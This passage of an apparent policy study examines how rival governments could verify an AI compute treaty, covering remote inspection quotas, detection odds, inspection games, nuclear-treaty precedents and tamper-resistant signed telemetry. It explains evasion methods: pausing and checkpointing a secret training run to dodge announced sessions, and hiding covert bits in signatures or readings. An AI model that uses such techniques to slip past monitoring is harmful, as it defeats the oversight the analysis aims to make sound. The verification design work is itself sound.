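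The parties would also need a basis for setting the quotas. Territory makes sense for aircraft, which have ground to cover, but it has little to do with how much AI training a country can do. The number of chips in a country is a better guide, although each government would then have a reason to understate it, since fewer chips would mean fewer sessions. If quotas depended on the number of sites, an operator might declare a whole campus as one site.

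Equal quotas can also give unequal coverage. Suppose the United States declares 40 sites and China 20, and each accepts eight sessions a year. American inspectors could then reach 40 percent of the Chinese sites, but Chinese inspectors could reach only 20 percent of the American ones. Fixing the share of sites that each side can reach may be fairer, so that the quota grows as a country builds more sites. The two countries could use chip counts to decide which buildings go on the list, because visits to buildings too small to matter would waste the quota.

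### The odds with eight sessions

Take a country with 40 declared sites that accepts eight sessions a year, each at a different site chosen at random. Let N be the number of sites, d the number that are breaking the agreement and n the number of sessions. The chance that at least one session reaches a violating site is

1 − C(N − d, n) ÷ C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to pick n sites out of N, and C(N − d, n) is the number of ways to pick n sites that are all innocent. With a single violating site the formula reduces to n ÷ N, which here is 8 ÷ 40, or 20 percent.

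That figure assumes the violation lasts all year. If a government cheats with one 90-day training run, only about two of the eight sessions fall within the run, and the chance drops to 2 ÷ 40, or 5 percent. A government that made one such run every year would have a 77 percent chance of going five years without a session that could catch the violation.

A session at a violating site can also miss the violation, because the readings may not show it. The last column of the table assumes that 30 percent of such sessions miss it. This rate is invented for illustration, and the real one depends on which readings the treaty allows.

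| Violation | Sessions that fall within it | Chance of a visit | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site, all year | 8 | 20% | 14% |
| Two sites, all year | 8 | 36% | 26% |
| Ten sites, all year | 8 | 92% | 81% |
| One site, 90 days | about 2 | 5% | 3.5% |
| Ten sites, 90 days | about 2 | 44% | 32% |

Splitting a run among ten sites makes a visit to at least one of them much more likely. But detection would improve less than the table suggests, because each site would be doing only a tenth of the work and would look less suspicious.

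To have an even chance of visiting the single 90-day run, the observing party would need 20 sessions in those 90 days, or about 81 a year. If the whole American Open Skies quota of 42 flights were converted into sessions, the chance would be 26 percent. With the 21 flights that one state may fly over another, it would be 13 percent. Concentrating on the right sites helps more. If only ten of the 40 sites have enough chips for such a run, using the original eight sessions on those ten gives a 20 percent chance of visiting it.

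Inspectors can also raise false alarms. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes inspection models that include both the chance of missing a violation and the chance of a false alarm at an innocent site. If each session had a 2 percent chance of a false alarm, a government that kept the agreement would still face at least one accusation in about 15 percent of years. That is slightly higher than the chance of detecting one site that cheats all year. An alarm would therefore be weak evidence by itself, and the treaty would need a way to follow it up, such as a second session that does not count against the quota.

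### Notice

Under Open Skies, the observed party learns the route about a day before takeoff. Dunay and colleagues think this is long enough to hide mobile equipment, though it leaves some surprise. Lindley, in *Cooperative Airborne Monitoring*, also estimates that the observed party has about 24 hours to hide things.

An operator cannot move a data center in a day but can stop its work in minutes. Engineers regularly save the state of a training run to disk so that they can resume it after a fault. With a day's warning, an operator could save a secret run, load ordinary customer work for the session and resume the run afterwards. The operator would lose perhaps five days of training, so with a 5 percent chance of a visit the expected loss is about six hours. If sessions showed only live readings, giving as much notice as the Open Skies Treaty required would bring the chance of detection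 close to zero.

Aircraft need notice because a crew has to land, have its equipment checked and fit in with air traffic. A network connection needs none of this, so the observing party could name the facility when the session starts. The other remedy is to store readings. If a session also covered the previous 90 days, pausing the run would not hide it, and an unexplained pause just after the notice arrived might look suspicious. A session could also find the run up to 90 days after it finished, which would double the chance that a session covers it, to about 10 percent. Records going back a year would raise that chance to around 25 percent.

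All of this requires that the operator cannot rewrite the records. The extra detections would also come late. Daley argues that a system that finds a forbidden run after the model has been trained and copied "provides information, not a warning," and Daley's agreement is meant to provide warning.

### Watching every site all the time

Eight four-day sessions a year cover 32 of the 14,600 site-days at 40 sites, or 0.2 percent. Continuous monitoring would cover all of them, so a 90-day run at a declared site could no longer fall between visits, and the chance of detecting it would depend entirely on the readings. With the same 30 percent miss rate, that chance would be 70 percent instead of 3.5 percent. Watching for longer might not raise it much, because a disguise that works against a power meter on the first day will probably still work on the ninetieth.

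False alarms become a much bigger problem. If software assessed each site once a week and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the weeks with no violation, it would produce about 42 false alarms a year. Reducing that to one a year would require an error rate of about one in 2,000.

The main reason to limit the number of remote sessions is to protect secrets, since a continuous feed would show a rival the working patterns of every laboratory in the country. A government could therefore allow more sessions if each revealed less, and it might accept a hundred very coarse readings more easily than eight detailed ones. Cost is a weak reason for a quota, because another session costs almost nothing once the equipment is in place. Observation flights, by contrast, need aircraft and crews, and they have priority over other traffic. Dunay and colleagues mention a test flight over Frankfurt that shut the airport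 to everyone else for about an hour and a half.

One compromise would be for equipment inside each facility to log everything and keep the log there, as in Cankaya's scheme of stored traffic and random checks. Occasional sessions would each open only a small part of the log. Another would be a constant feed of a few crude measurements, such as hourly power use, with a quota of detailed sessions for following up anything odd. Daley favors continuous checking during training and a fast procedure for challenges. The second compromise is closer to that, because under the first, nobody would notice a problem until someone opened the log.

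### Why a rationed inspector should be unpredictable

The sampling formula assumes that a violation stays fixed, but a government that is cheating can count the sessions and choose when to cheat. In the early 1960s mathematicians began to study this problem as an inspection game, in which an inspector with a limited number of visits plays against someone who may break the rules. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) models an inspector who may examine a fixed number of items or events in a fixed period, and one of its examples is seismic events under a nuclear test ban. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field that grew out of this work and presents it as an extension of ordinary statistical testing.

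In a very small version of the game, the year has two halves and the inspector has one session. The other side wants to cheat once, and the inspector always catches it if the session falls in the same half. The other side gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if it is caught.

An inspector who always uses the session in the first half leaves the second half free for cheating. One who always saves it leaves the first half free. The best plan, from the general solution that von Stengel gives in *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), is to inspect in the first half with probability 1/3 and otherwise wait. The cheater then has two options:

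- It can cheat at once. It is caught one time in three and succeeds two times in three, for an average gain of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.
- It can wait. One time in three the inspector has already used the session, and the cheater gains 1 in safety. Otherwise an inspection is certain to come, so it behaves and gains nothing. The average is again 1/3.

Neither option is better for the cheater, so it cannot profit from timing, whereas a predictable inspector would have let it gain 1. The cheater's best plan is to cheat in the first half with probability 1/3. Even so, if both sides follow their best plans, the cheater gets away with a violation in four years out of nine and is caught in only one.

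The inspector waits more often than not because a session deters cheating only until it is used. With a heavier penalty, the inspector should wait even more often. If the cheater loses 10 instead of 1 when caught, the inspector should use the session in the first half only one time in twelve, and the cheater's average gain falls to 1/12. An observing party that uses its whole quota by September therefore gives the other side three months without risk.

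The size of the penalty matters just as much in the larger example. A government that faces a 5 percent chance of detection expects to profit from cheating unless the penalty is at least 19 times the gain. With a 20 percent chance, a penalty of four times the gain is enough. If governments see a lead in AI as decisive, few treaties can impose a penalty 19 times its value.

Inspectors may do better by announcing the odds of an inspection. Von Stengel shows that if the inspector publicly commits to a random schedule, the other side's best response is to obey the rules while any inspections remain. The inspector has to keep to the announced probabilities, and the results of the draw have to stay secret. Two governments could arrange this with a lottery that neither controls. After the last session, however, the observed party knows that none remain and no longer has this reason to obey. A treaty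 might avoid this by fixing only the average number of sessions per year. If a weekly draw had an 8 in 52 chance of triggering a session, some years would have four sessions and others twelve, and the observed party could never be sure that no more were coming.

The same reasoning counts against requiring every visit to go to a different site. That rule gives eight visits the best chance of finding a violation that lasts all year, but with it, operators also know that inspectors won't return to a site they have visited. Allowing repeat visits lowers the chance of reaching a single site that violates all year only from 20 to 18 percent, and it keeps every site open to inspection.

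Inspectors also have to decide whether to inspect a few sites thoroughly or many briefly. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* analyzes this choice for two inspected parties, with International Atomic Energy Agency nuclear inspections in mind. The inspector should put all the effort into one party, chosen at random, if each extra hour adds more than the one before, and spread it over both if the first hours are the most productive. Spreading the effort probably suits power readings, because even a brief look shows whether a building is busy. Concentrating it may be better for rerunning a laboratory's recorded work, because a check that stops halfway proves little.

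These models leave out most of the politics. According to *Inspection games in arms control*, work since 1985 has tried to combine the political and technical sides, partly in response to the perceived failures of nuclear inspection in Iraq and North Korea. The dispute over a nuclear test ban shows how much politics can matter.

### Three inspections or seven

From 1958 to 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could detect underground explosions from far away but could not always tell them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted a yearly quota of visits to suspicious sites. Time's *Test Ban Chronology* records that in August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections, while the United States wanted 20. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, and the Soviets were offering two or three.

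Daley describes the quotas of three and seven visits as political judgments about how much doubt each government could live with, rather than the findings of technical experts. The American position had started from a calculation, however. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces the figure of 20 to the idea of sampling 20 percent of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory, which implies about a hundred events a year. Either quota would have been fairly useful against a long series of secret tests but poor at catching just one. If one of the hundred events had been a secret test and inspectors chose among them at random, seven visits would have had a 7 percent chance of finding it, and three visits a 3 percent chance. If ten had been secret tests, the chances of finding at least one would have been 53 and 27 percent.

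Inspectors would have used clues to choose which events to inspect, rather than choosing at random. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, dated December 28, 1962, Kennedy (1963) objected to a Soviet suggestion that inspections should take place only in earthquake zones. An unexplained tremor outside those zones would be highly suspicious, and Kennedy wanted the right to use the quota there. Good clues can make a small quota much more effective, provided the observing party is free to follow them. A satellite image of a data center running hot at an unexpected time might similarly help that party decide when to use a remote session.

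The letter was also meant to clear up a misunderstanding. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered to accept two to four inspections, while Dean insisted that the only figure mentioned was eight to ten. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* adds that no interpreter had been present. Khrushchev replied that inspections were generally unnecessary and that Moscow was offering two or three only for the sake of agreement. Burr and Montford report that Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could settle how inspections would work. But on July 15, 1963, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but left underground testing legal.

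Khrushchev's memoirs suggest why four more visits seemed such a large concession. He wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." A government that is behind in AI might refuse sessions for the same reason, even if it did not plan to cheat.

The negotiators also discussed something close to remote monitoring. Khrushchev offered three automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil, which diplomats nicknamed black boxes. Kennedy called the idea helpful but said all three locations lay outside the most active earthquake zones, where the stations would have been most useful for ruling out innocent events. He also wanted outside observers to visit the stations periodically and check them with portable seismometers. The Americans thought instruments could reduce the number of inspections but not replace them.

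### Missile telemetry

The nearest thing to a treaty quota on telemetry comes from missile testing. During a test flight, a missile radios measurements such as its acceleration to engineers on the ground, and anyone with a suitable receiver can pick up the signal. START I, the 1991 American-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, banned encrypting these broadcasts, with limited exceptions. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that START I called for open sharing of the data so that each side could follow the development of the other's missiles. The data was less necessary under START I's successor, New START, because that treaty did not limit new types of missile. It required the two sides to exchange recordings from at most five tests a year.

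The two governments kept the exchange mainly for openness, so five was not an estimate of how many recordings it takes to catch a cheater. A compute threshold is more like START I, because the telemetry itself would have to show whether a state was complying, and a handful of recordings a year would be a poor model for it. Also, if the observed party may choose which five recordings to hand over, it can leave out the one it most wants to hide.

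The New START exchange no longer exists. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia suspended its participation in early 2023 and stopped sending telemetry, and the United States then took countermeasures. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentioned reports that the two countries would keep talking about a replacement, but the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) found no active negotiations that month.

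Satellites and radar can detect a missile launch from outside the country, so while the arrangement lasted, each side could count the other's tests and knew roughly how many it had no recordings of. A training run begins without any such signal, so an observing party with eight sessions a year would not know how many runs it had missed.

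## Making data both sides can trust, and sharing it

A remote session depends on a device that sits in one country and sends readings to a rival country. The observing party needs to know that each reading comes from that device and that nobody has changed it on the way. The observed party, or host, controls the building, the power supply and the cable, so it could interfere. The host, in turn, worries that the device may be sending more than the agreed reading. Ordinary encryption would make this worse, because the host couldn't read the messages to check what they contain.

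### Seismic stations and missile silos

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, met this problem while working on how to monitor a complete ban on nuclear tests. The monitoring would rely on seismographs on the other side's soil, much like the black boxes Khrushchev had offered Kennedy. Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* records that in the late 1970s the laboratory took less than 18 months to field the National Seismic Station, an unstaffed observatory.

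*Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, explains how to protect such a station from tampering. Engineers would put the seismometers in a steel tube, lower it into a drilled hole and fill the hole with concrete. The seismometers would then record any attempt to dig the tube out. The station would send about 10⁸ bits (12.5 megabytes) a day, digitally signed to show where they came from. Neither government could safely hold the signing key, since a government embarrassed by a reading might say that the official in charge of the key had defected and forged the reading. So once both sides had sealed the device, it had to generate its own key.

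A plan to count missiles made the host's worry much more serious. Under President Carter, the United States considered moving 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos, using trucks that looked the same whether or not they carried a missile. A Soviet first strike would have had to hit all 1,000 silos. Each silo would contain a Soviet sensor that reported a single signed bit, meaning "missile" or "no missile," so that Moscow could confirm there were no more than 100 missiles without learning where they were.

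The plan would have failed if a sensor could secretly send ten extra bits, because ten bits can distinguish 1,024 silos. The United States never carried out the plan, but research into whether a sensor could send those bits started a new branch of cryptography.

### Proof without secrecy

Authentication without secrecy is proof that a message is genuine and unaltered, while the host can still read all of it. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, describes a message of m bits with r extra bits that serve only as proof. With his example of 48 bits of message and 16 of proof, it works like this:

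1. The device takes a 48-bit reading and adds 16 zeros to the end.
2. It scrambles all 64 bits with a secret encryption key, so that every bit of the result depends on every bit of the original.
3. The host unscrambles the result with a separate decryption key, which it received in advance. It checks that the message contains the expected reading, the 16 zeros and nothing else.
4. The host forwards the scrambled version. The observing party unscrambles it too, and accepts the reading if it ends in 16 zeros.

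The host can read messages but cannot write valid ones. If it alters or invents a message, the result unscrambles into an effectively random string, which has a 1 in 65,536 (2¹⁶) chance of ending in the required 16 zeros. With r zeros, the chance is 2⁻ʳ.

This requires a cipher with different keys for scrambling and unscrambling. If one key did both, a host that could read the messages could also forge them. To prevent this, the host would have to receive the key only after each message had been sent, and trust the sender until then.

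### The subliminal channel

Simmons then found a way to cheat. Suppose the device secretly has two encryption keys, and the host's decryption key reverses both. The device can encrypt each reading with the first key to send a hidden 0, or with the second to send a hidden 1. Either way, the host decrypts the message and finds the reading it expected. The observing party knows both keys, so it can tell which one the device used and learns one extra bit. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

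The hidden bit weakens the proof because twice as many strings now pass as genuine, which gives a forger a 1 in 32,768 chance of success per attempt. Each further hidden bit doubles that chance, and a device that hides l bits has r − l bits of proof left. Hiding the ten bits that identify a silo would leave six bits of proof, and a forger would have a 1 in 64 chance.

Digital signatures removed even this cost. In a scheme by Taher Elgamal, the signer picks a fresh random number k for every message and calculates a signature with two halves, x and y, that satisfy

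m = ux + ky (mod p − 1)

where m is the message, u is the secret signing key and p is a public prime number. The host knows everything in the equation except u and k. A dishonest device can put a hidden message in place of k, and an accomplice who knows u can solve the equation to read it. The hidden message can be as long as the open one, and the signature remains valid. The accomplice can also use u to forge signatures, which gives the host a second reason to worry about who knows the key.

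A device can leak a few bits through its signatures even if nobody else knows its key. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes how the device can try random numbers until an agreed part of the signature matches the hidden bits. Ten bits would take about a thousand tries, which is very little work for a modern chip.

For AI telemetry, the signature might be able to hide much more information than the reading. A power meter that signed one reading an hour, using a 256-bit random number for each signature, could leak 6,144 bits a day. *Agentic Witnessing* set its leakage limit at about 80 bits for a whole session. The hidden bits could reveal when each large job started and stopped, the kind of detail that hourly averages are supposed to remove.

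### The host as active warden

Simmons illustrated the problem with two prisoners who exchange letters through a warden. The warden reads every letter but cannot find the hidden message. *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) proposed an active warden, who changes each message to destroy anything hidden in it while leaving the proof intact. In a treaty, the host would be the warden.

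The device first sends its reading openly, then proves that the reading is genuine by answering random questions from the observing party. Leaving out some details, each round works as follows, with all arithmetic done modulo a large number whose factors the device keeps secret:

1. The device picks a number t and sends X = tᵉ, where e is a known power.
2. The observing party sends a random question.
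3. The device replies with Y = t × s. Only the device can calculate s, the correct answer for that reading and that question, but anyone can calculate sᵉ.
4. The observing party checks that Yᵉ = X × sᵉ.

A dishonest device could hide a message in its choice of t. To prevent this, the host picks a random number w and multiplies X by wᵉ and Y by w as they pass through. Both sides of the equation gain the same factor, so a genuine reading still passes. The observing party now receives t × w instead of t, and because w is random, the product reveals nothing about the device's choice. The host does not need to know whether the device hid anything, and it cannot forge a reading because it cannot calculate s.

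The observing party's questions could carry hidden instructions to the device, so the host randomizes those as well. It first commits to a random string, fixing it without revealing it. It then combines the string with the question, sends the result to the device and reveals the string, so that the observing party can check that the host did not cheat.

The device can still leak one bit by deliberately giving a wrong answer and forcing the host to stop the exchange, though the host sees this happen. It can also hide information in the public key it announces at the start, but only once. Leaks through timing or signal strength are harder to prevent. A device might reply slightly early or late, or vary the strength of its signal, and multiplying numbers doesn't change either. Desmedt refers to an earlier remedy by Simmons for such analog signals. A host could, for example, store each message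 and send it on from its own equipment at a fixed time.

The exchange convinces only the party that asks the questions, which is a limitation if the data are to go to other countries. Anyone shown a recording later has no reason to believe it, because two accomplices could have invented both the questions and the answers. Desmedt also designed a version that produces permanent signatures, but considered it less practical.

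### Sealed devices in a data center

Nuclear monitoring supplies many of the tools that an AI agreement would need. Sandia National Laboratories (2019) lists three rules for sealed sensors: the sensor must sign all data at the source, number its messages consecutively, and destroy its signing key if anyone opens the case. The numbering keeps the host from dropping an awkward reading unnoticed. If message 5,118 arrives right after message 5,116, the observing party knows one is missing.

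The Red Box, a device for monitoring nuclear warheads described by Benz, Tolk and Tanner (2014), would suit a building with several instruments. It checks that data come from authentic monitoring equipment, then signs the data and gives them to the host. The host reviews the data and forwards them to the other side. The parties can add or remove instruments later. In a data center, the instruments could be power meters and network taps.

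The forwarding could use a one-way link, such as an optical fiber with a light source at the building's end and only a detector at the other. Such a link conflicts with Desmedt's method, which requires sending questions into the building. *Nuclear Command and Control* suggests the simpler remedy of using a signature scheme without a random number, such as RSA. In RSA's basic form, every message has exactly one valid signature, so the device cannot vary the signature, and the host can check it before it leaves. That is probably the better choice for routine telemetry. Promising that the device will choose its random numbers by a fixed rule would not be enough, because the host cannot see whether it did.

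The reading itself can also carry hidden data. Simmons assumed that the host already knows what the message should contain, so the host would need its own meter beside the sealed one. Two meters rarely agree exactly, so small differences would not reveal tampering. If the last digit of an hourly reading could be anything from 0 to 9 without arousing suspicion, the device could hide about 3.3 bits an hour, or 80 bits a day. Rounding the readings more coarsely would reduce this, but a value near a rounding boundary could still plausibly be reported as either the higher or the lower figure.

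If one side builds the devices, the other may suspect hidden functions. *Nuclear Command and Control* mentions proposals in which one party makes several devices and the other takes some of them apart. Suppose the builder supplies ten devices, and the other side installs one at random and dismantles the other nine. If the builder has tampered with one device, it has a one in ten chance of being installed. If the builder has tampered with two or more, at least one will always be taken apart. In a larger treaty, where 40 sites need a device each and the builder supplies 80, a single bad device has an even chance of being installed. All this assumes that the side dismantling the devices can recognize tampering, which is much easier with a simple circuit than with a modern processor.

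Once installed, the device may spend years in a building that the host controls. In *Authentication Without Secrets* (2015), Pierson and Robertson warn that a sophisticated adversary with physical access may be able to extract a secret key. The host could then sign any reading it liked. They call systems that rely on a secret key brittle, because these systems fail completely once the key is exposed. They also looked at recognizing devices by physical features that are hard to copy, but the known methods require processing much more data.

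The international network that monitors for nuclear tests uses other safeguards alongside signatures. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014), its equipment sits in locked vaults or buildings with intrusion switches. Analysts also look for sudden changes in a station's background signal and compare each station with the rest of the network. Inspectors of a data center could similarly compare its power meter with the electricity supplier's records. These comparisons help because a signature cannot show whether the host has staged false conditions in front of an untampered sensor.

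In his 1988 paper *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons proposed linking two or more authentication channels so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. Nobody can forge a reading undetected unless all the parties conspire, and every party can read all the data. This also protects the host, because its rival cannot invent a violation. After nearly two decades of work, Simmons called this a complete technical solution, but he assumed that a suitable sensor already existed and that the only way to cheat was to tamper with its data.

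### When the cryptography breaks

Simmons's paper on subliminal channels used two signature schemes. Within a week of his presenting it, J. M. Pollard broke the one Simmons considered more practical.

The same thing happened in July 2026 to HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers and a candidate for an American standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that the AI company's researchers had used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find a much better attack. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* reports that the model cut HAWK's effective key strength in half in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. Halving the strength of a scheme that takes 2¹²⁸ steps to break reduces the number of steps to 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and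 withdrew the scheme on July 29 (The Hacker News, 2026).

No production system was affected, but if a treaty had sealed HAWK into its sensors, the observing party could no longer have been sure that new readings were genuine, and both governments would have had to open devices designed never to be opened. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) describes a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two other schemes, both current standards and one of them for signatures. Both remain secure, and the attack is far from practical, but a treaty would have to last for years.

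The device therefore has to be designed from the start so that its signing electronics can be replaced. They could go in a separate module, which technicians from both sides could swap without disturbing the sensor. Updating the device over the network would be quicker, but a one-way link prevents this, and a host would have good reason to fear letting a rival send new software into its building. The parties could also sign every reading with two schemes that rely on different mathematics, so that a single discovery would not break both.

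A large quantum computer would break RSA, so a long-lived treaty should use a different signature scheme. But HAWK and the current standard, ML-DSA, both allow many valid signatures for the same message. With either one, a rigged device could again hide information in its choice of signature, and the host would need some form of active warden.

Old records need protection too, because someone who breaks the scheme used to authenticate readings in 2030 can forge a reading dated 2028. Comparing it with the copies that other governments received in 2028, which the forger cannot change, can reveal the forgery.

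### Two vaults and a telephone line

Two rivals, the United States and Russia, tried monitoring each other's nuclear material remotely in the 1990s. On March 31, 1995, the Department of Energy's *Unprecedented Collaboration Between U.S. and Russia Enables Remote Monitoring of Nuclear Materials* announced an experimental system at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow and Argonne National Laboratory-West in Idaho. Each institution had fitted sensors and cameras to a vault of highly enriched uranium, which can be used in weapons. When someone entered a vault, the sensors started the cameras and a computer stored the pictures, which the other side could fetch over a telephone line.

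Corbell adds in *Demonstration of bilateral U.S. and Russian remote monitoring system* that each site had at least 10 kilograms of the uranium, and that each country tried both roles, as the operator of a monitored building and as the user at the other end. The system recorded access to the material but was not a real-time alarm. Sukhoruchkin, Shmelev and Roumiantsev describe a follow-on program in *Remote Monitoring Transparency Program*. It aimed to incorporate Russian technology and to monitor uranium and plutonium from dismantled weapons without compromising either country's security.

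Sandia ran similar trials with Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. *The Sandia/Arzamas-16 Magazine-to-Magazine Remote Monitoring Field Trial*, by Nilsen, Damico and colleagues, lists them in order of scale, from single containers to storage magazines to whole facilities. One purpose was to reduce the need for intrusive visits. Sandia Lab News' *Cooperative monitoring goes online as field trial expands to storage magazines* reports that the first containers were empty and that anyone could watch the live sensor data on the web. Sandia unveiled its own storage magazine in November 1997, and the Russian one was due to go online by July 1998.

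These trials are probably the closest precedent for negotiated remote access. Two nuclear rivals let each other collect data over a network from inside sensitive buildings, and their engineers solved the practical problems together. But this was an easier case than AI. Nothing is supposed to happen in a storage vault, so a camera that starts only when someone enters reveals little about a country's weapons program. A data center is busy all day, and its pattern of work is secret. The trials were also experiments between laboratories, so neither government had to rely on the results to judge whether the other was cheating.

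The sequence of the Sandia trials is still worth copying. Two governments could first put a meter on an empty server rack, then try to cheat each other's equipment, and connect a working cluster only after both were satisfied.

### What Open Skies did with its film

Article IX of the *Treaty on Open Skies* requires data collected on a flight to stay on board until the flight is over, and the crew may not transmit any of them from the air. Both sides watch as the film and tapes go into sealed containers. The observed party's laboratory has three days from the aircraft's arrival at the point of exit to develop the film, or the observing party's laboratory has ten days from the aircraft's departure. The side not developing the film may send up to two officials to watch the containers being opened and every later step, and a test strip on each roll helps both sides check the quality of the processing.

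Both parties get the pictures. If there is one negative, the observing party may keep it and the observed party gets a copy made directly from it. If there are two, the party that did not provide the aircraft chooses which one to take. The aircraft's owner therefore gains nothing by putting worse film in one camera, since it might end up with that roll itself. Any other member may ask the observing party for a copy, but must tell the observed party that it has asked.

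Some of these rules would carry over to AI easily. A device could keep its readings inside the building until a session ended, and both sides could then compute a hash of the whole log, which would expose any later change. The host would keep a full copy, so it would know exactly what its rival had. But the ban on transmitting data in flight, if applied to AI, would rule out live remote viewing. Waiting a few days would do little harm if a session only looked at stored records, but it could be harmful if the data showed that a forbidden run was under way, so a crude live feed might need separate rules.

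If the data is shared, the same key also can't be used for both signing and checking, because every member could then forge readings. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) recommends public-key authentication for treaties with many members. With this method, anyone can check a reading, but only the device has the key needed to sign it.

### Rivals or a secretariat

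Instead of letting rivals watch each other, a treaty can have an international secretariat receive the data and report what it finds. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also compared these arrangements in their 33 treaties, which date from 1959 to 2015 and come from a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in Sweden. In two-party treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. In treaties with more members, international bodies supplied the inspectors 47.4 percent of the time, about ten times the rate in two-party treaties. These bodies also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

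An agreement in which the United States and China monitored each other remotely would be historically unusual. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union sent inspectors to monitor each other's missile factories in person. About thirty American inspectors lived beside a plant in Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked every truck that left.

The difference has at least two possible explanations. Permanent equipment makes more sense for a body that covers many places, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. States may also accept a camera from a neutral agency that they would refuse from an enemy. The figures cannot separate these explanations, and 33 treaties is a small sample. Only the second explanation would be a reason to prefer a secretariat in a two-country agreement.

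The technology works either way. Corbell's *Technical results of Y-12/IAEA field trial of remote monitoring system* describes a trial that sent data from a uranium vault in Tennessee to the IAEA by satellite and telephone. The data included video, radiation measurements and the state of the seals on the containers.

A secretariat could keep the detailed records and tell the rival only whether they show a violation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that its findings would also be harder to dismiss as politically motivated. But it would need experts who can recognize a disguised training run. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put an international inspector's pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The secretariat's archive would also be an obvious target for spies. Governments are unlikely to let the secretariat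 alone judge whether a rival is complying if they believe the rival's next training run could decide the balance of power.

A combination may be more acceptable. The secretariat could add its own signature to each reading, alongside those of the two rivals, as in Simmons's linked channels. Neither rival could then forge evidence alone, and both could still reach their own conclusions.

### Who gets a copy

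Small states have an even stronger case for copies of AI data than for Open Skies photographs. Most have no large training clusters, but a race between the two leading countries would affect them too. With their own copies, they could check an accusation by either side instead of taking it on trust. The copies would also help protect the record, since a government that wanted to rewrite it would have to change copies in many countries.

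However, a log of power use and network traffic is harder to interpret than a photograph of an airfield. A small state without specialists might still have to ask one of the rivals to explain its copy. It would need training or a shared analysis office as well as the data.

Every additional copy also adds a place from which secrets can leak. If, to use an invented figure, each recipient had a 2 percent chance of losing the data to a spy in a given year, the chance of at least one leak among thirty recipients would be about 45 percent. A hostile intelligence service would target the recipient with the weakest security.

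Commercial secrets may be harder to protect than military ones. A member state might be home to a competitor of the company whose cluster data it receives, and that competitor could use utilization records to estimate when a new model was likely to appear. Under Article IX, members may use the data only for the treaty's purposes. But the observed party cannot check what thirty governments do with their copies, so this falls well short of what Daley means by filterability. The burden would also be uneven, because members without large data centers would receive everyone else's secrets without revealing any of their own.

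These risks are a reason to share more data with some recipients than with others. Every member could receive coarse totals for each facility, with signatures it could check, while only the two rivals or the secretariat received the detailed records. If the totals were rounded before signing, the device would have to sign both the rounded and the detailed versions, because shortening a signed record invalidates its signature. Small states could then confirm that a facility had used far more power than its owner declared, but they would still depend on someone with access to the details to find out whether the extra power had gone into a forbidden training run.

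## What consent changes in law and between governments

Negotiated access might be more legitimate than hacking in three ways: the observing party may be acting lawfully, the other side is less likely to mistake it for an attacker, and it can show other governments what it found. A treaty could provide one of these benefits without the others. How much a treaty improves lawfulness depends on whether the hacking it replaces is unlawful, which international lawyers dispute.

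### Whether hacking to check a treaty is unlawful

The argument is mostly about sovereignty, which includes a state's exclusive right to exercise governmental power on its own territory. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another's territory unless some rule permits it. Terry (2024), in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*, argues that this prohibition covers hacking. A spy can copy files from a foreign server without leaving home, but the copying happens where the server is. The target state's own authorities would often need a court order to read the same files, which suggests to Terry that reading them is an act of government.

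On this view, an intrusion is illegal even if it does no damage. A foreign aircraft violates a country's sovereignty just by entering its airspace without permission, and American officials took that position in 2023 about a Chinese surveillance balloon. An American agency that broke into a Chinese data center to copy a job schedule would likewise have broken the law, even if every machine kept running normally.

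The main statement of the opposite view is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential but non-binding study of the law on cyber operations. According to the think tank interface, the experts behind the manual agreed that customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding, does not prohibit espionage as such. Most of them thought that a remote operation violates sovereignty only if it causes damage or loss of function, or interferes with a function that belongs to government. Copying a log probably does none of these.

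The United Kingdom goes further and denies that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. It relies instead on the ban on intervention, which covers only coercive acts. The table shows how the three views apply to an AI cluster.

| Act | Any unauthorized entry is a breach | A breach requires harmful effects | Sovereignty is not a separate rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a usage log unnoticed | Unlawful | Probably lawful | Lawful unless it breaks another rule |
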